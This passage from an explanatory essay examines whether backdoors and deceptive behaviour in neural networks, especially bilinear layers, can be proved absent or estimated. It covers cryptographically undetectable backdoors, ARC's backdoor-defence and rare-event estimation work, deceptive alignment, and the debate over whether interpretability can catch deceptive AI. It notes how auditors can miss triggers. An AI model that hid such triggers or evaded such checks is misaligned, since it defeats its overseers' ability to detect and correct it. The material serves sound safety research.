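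The problem was unexplained noise in the weights. The proof had to allow for the worst case for each piece of noise, and these allowances added up. The experiment also proved only a minimum accuracy, which is a weaker claim than the absence of a behaviour. A proof that the model is right on at least 99% of its input lists would still allow any behaviour on up to 168,000 of them, which could easily include those that activate a backdoor with one fixed trigger.

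### Backdoors that someone has hidden

Someone could also deliberately design a backdoor to be hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a person who trains a network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even with full access to the weights. Their proof for full access covers only particular networks with a layer of random features built from cosines or ReLUs, so it does not apply to bilinear layers.

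The question remains open for bilinear networks. A single layer has little room to hide a behaviour because its symmetric interaction matrices determine its function and their eigenvalues are easy to calculate. But with biases, bilinear layers can compute any logic gate on inputs of 0 and 1, so a deep enough stack can compute whatever an ordinary digital circuit can. Such networks probably face at least some of the difficulties that cryptography creates for circuits.

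The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, says it is trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano and colleagues at ARC, 2024) treats backdoor detection as a game. An attacker changes how a function behaves on a trigger input but leaves its behaviour the same on almost all other inputs. The defender receives the changed function and an input, and has to say whether the input is the trigger. The trigger is random, so the attacker cannot choose one that suits the attack.

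Christiano and colleagues show that if a computer can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, it can also efficiently defend that class. They also show that, under a cryptographic assumption, efficient defence is impossible for ordinary digital circuits of reasonable size. Decision trees are easier to defend than to learn.

This theory is encouraging for shallow bilinear networks. A classifier that answers yes or no according to the sign of one bilinear layer's output is a linear classifier on products of inputs. Computers can learn such classifiers efficiently, so this one should be defendable in this sense. Each extra layer greatly increases the number of coefficients, and for deep networks the result about circuits is more relevant. Even a successful defence only detects a trigger when it arrives and, like the monitor that Zhong and Raghunathan tested, does not prove beforehand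 that no trigger exists.

### Estimating how rare a behaviour is

A more modest aim than proving absence is to estimate the probability of a bad output that is too rare to appear in tests. If a behaviour occurs on one input in a billion, a tester would need about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An estimate from the weights might need far fewer calculations.

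For one bilinear layer with Gaussian inputs, the eigenvalues determine the whole distribution of outputs, including the chance of an extreme one, because the coordinates of the input along the eigenvectors are independent random numbers. ARC works on the much harder problem of estimating such chances for ordinary networks. In 2024, Wu and Hilton compared several methods for estimating the probability of rare tokens in small transformers. The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produce the token and then corrected for having searched. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values were less accurate. Hilton reports in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, that both kinds beat simple sampling.

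ARC's researchers then turned to simpler networks and a broader question. Their conjecture, which they call the matching sampling principle, is that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. According to Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update*, outperforming sampling became ARC's main goal in 2025, partly because it is more concrete than earlier goals and more directly connected to useful applications.

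ARC's 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* is the clearest success so far. The task is to estimate an MLP's average output over Gaussian inputs without running the MLP. For a single bilinear layer, the answer is the sum of the eigenvalues. Stacks of ordinary layers have no such formula, but ARC found a method that is more accurate than sampling when the layers are wide.

That result applies to untrained networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares it to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the remaining step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution that would serve as a compressed account of what the network has learned. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, gives a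 sense of how far away the extension to trained networks is. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough just to match sampling on most of the larger models, including one with only 432 parameters.

Even a perfect estimate would be weaker than a proof of absence, because it depends on how the inputs are chosen. In the earlier example with 256 dimensions, the chance that the added component contributes even half of its maximum on a random Gaussian input is about 1 in 10²⁹. An estimate of negligible risk would be correct for random inputs, but someone who knew the direction v could produce the effect every time. The estimates are more useful for behaviour that arises by accident, and for training. ARC hopes to use them to develop training methods that are less likely to produce deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims.

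### Behaviour that has no formula

Even if all these computational problems were solved and an auditor could find the worst input for any network, the auditor would still have to decide what to look for. "The score for 9 exceeds 10" is a statement about a number, but "the model deceives its user" depends on what the model represents as true, what the user believes, and whether the answer was meant to mislead. No one has a formula for any of these in terms of weights.

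An auditor could use a second network to classify answers as deceptive or not, then try to prove that the model never gives an answer that the second network would flag. But the proof would cover only what the second network flags, so it would still hold if the model gave a deceptive answer that the second network failed to flag.

A reader can miss a dormant behaviour even when the description of the weights is exact. If a bilinear layer implements part of a backdoor, its interaction matrices contain the relevant weights, but a reader could go through all the eigenvectors without recognising the backdoor, especially if the trigger is a combination of features that looks harmless or has no obvious name. When readers find nothing suspicious, that result therefore depends on their ability to recognise a backdoor as well as on what the network contains.

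One way to rule out dormant behaviour would be to prove that the network does only what it should. For a network that finds the largest of four numbers, correct behaviour has a short definition, so any deviation counts as an error and nobody has to imagine the possible backdoors. No such definition exists for open-ended conversation.

### Is assurance a reasonable aim?

Dooms and colleagues argue that we cannot meaningfully verify a network's safety or its alignment with human values without understanding its inner mechanisms. Pearce and colleagues suggest that weight-based interpretability may offer better safety guarantees because researchers could bound the effect of the leftover weights. The strength of that guarantee would depend on the size of the leftovers, which nobody has yet bounded for a trained bilinear language model. Pearce and colleagues also warn that methods that depend on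 a dataset may perform poorly on unfamiliar inputs. That is a reason to prefer weight-based methods, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular model.

Riggs makes a narrower case, for the small single-task models mentioned earlier. He thinks it is debatable whether researchers can fully understand tensor networks, but leans towards yes. He sees no need for a highly reliable model where failure does little harm, as with mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *Black boxes for low stakes, interpretable AI for high stakes* (2026) develops a similar idea for banks, electricity grids and medicine, and argues that completely interpretable models would be commercially valuable even if they were ten times less efficient. It puts medical imaging networks at roughly 10 to 150 million parameters, and suggests that such models could become a target for regulation.

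The sizes are realistic, since researchers have already trained bilinear language models with 500 million parameters, but complete interpretability remains unproven. The largest multilinear network whose features researchers have described from end to end is a three-layer digit classifier, and their pictures of those features were approximate.

Nanda (2025) makes the most direct objection in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doubts that interpretability will provide highly reliable safeguards, and he does not think its problems are qualitatively easier than those of testing a model from outside. Outside methods can also include monitoring or editing the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Nanda still thinks interpretability can improve safeguards as one method among several, and that this would justify the investment even if it helped only with systems less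 capable than superintelligence.

His forecast applies to the field's current direction "without major paradigm shifts". Someone who favours bilinear networks could reply that changing the architecture is such a shift, because it removes the approximation errors from describing nonlinear layers with tools such as SAEs. This reply is fair for a single layer, because ReLU networks have no equally simple equivalent of the eigenvalue bound. It is weaker for deep networks, because an exact polynomial can still be too hard to bound. It also doesn't address how to define deception.

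The two sides are partly talking about different systems. A controller for an electricity grid takes measurements and outputs switch settings, and an engineer can specify which settings are dangerous. If the network is shallow, an auditor might be able to prove that it never outputs those settings for any measurements within a stated range. Nanda is concerned with general models capable of deception. Those networks are much deeper than any that researchers have verified, and there is no formula for the forbidden behaviour.
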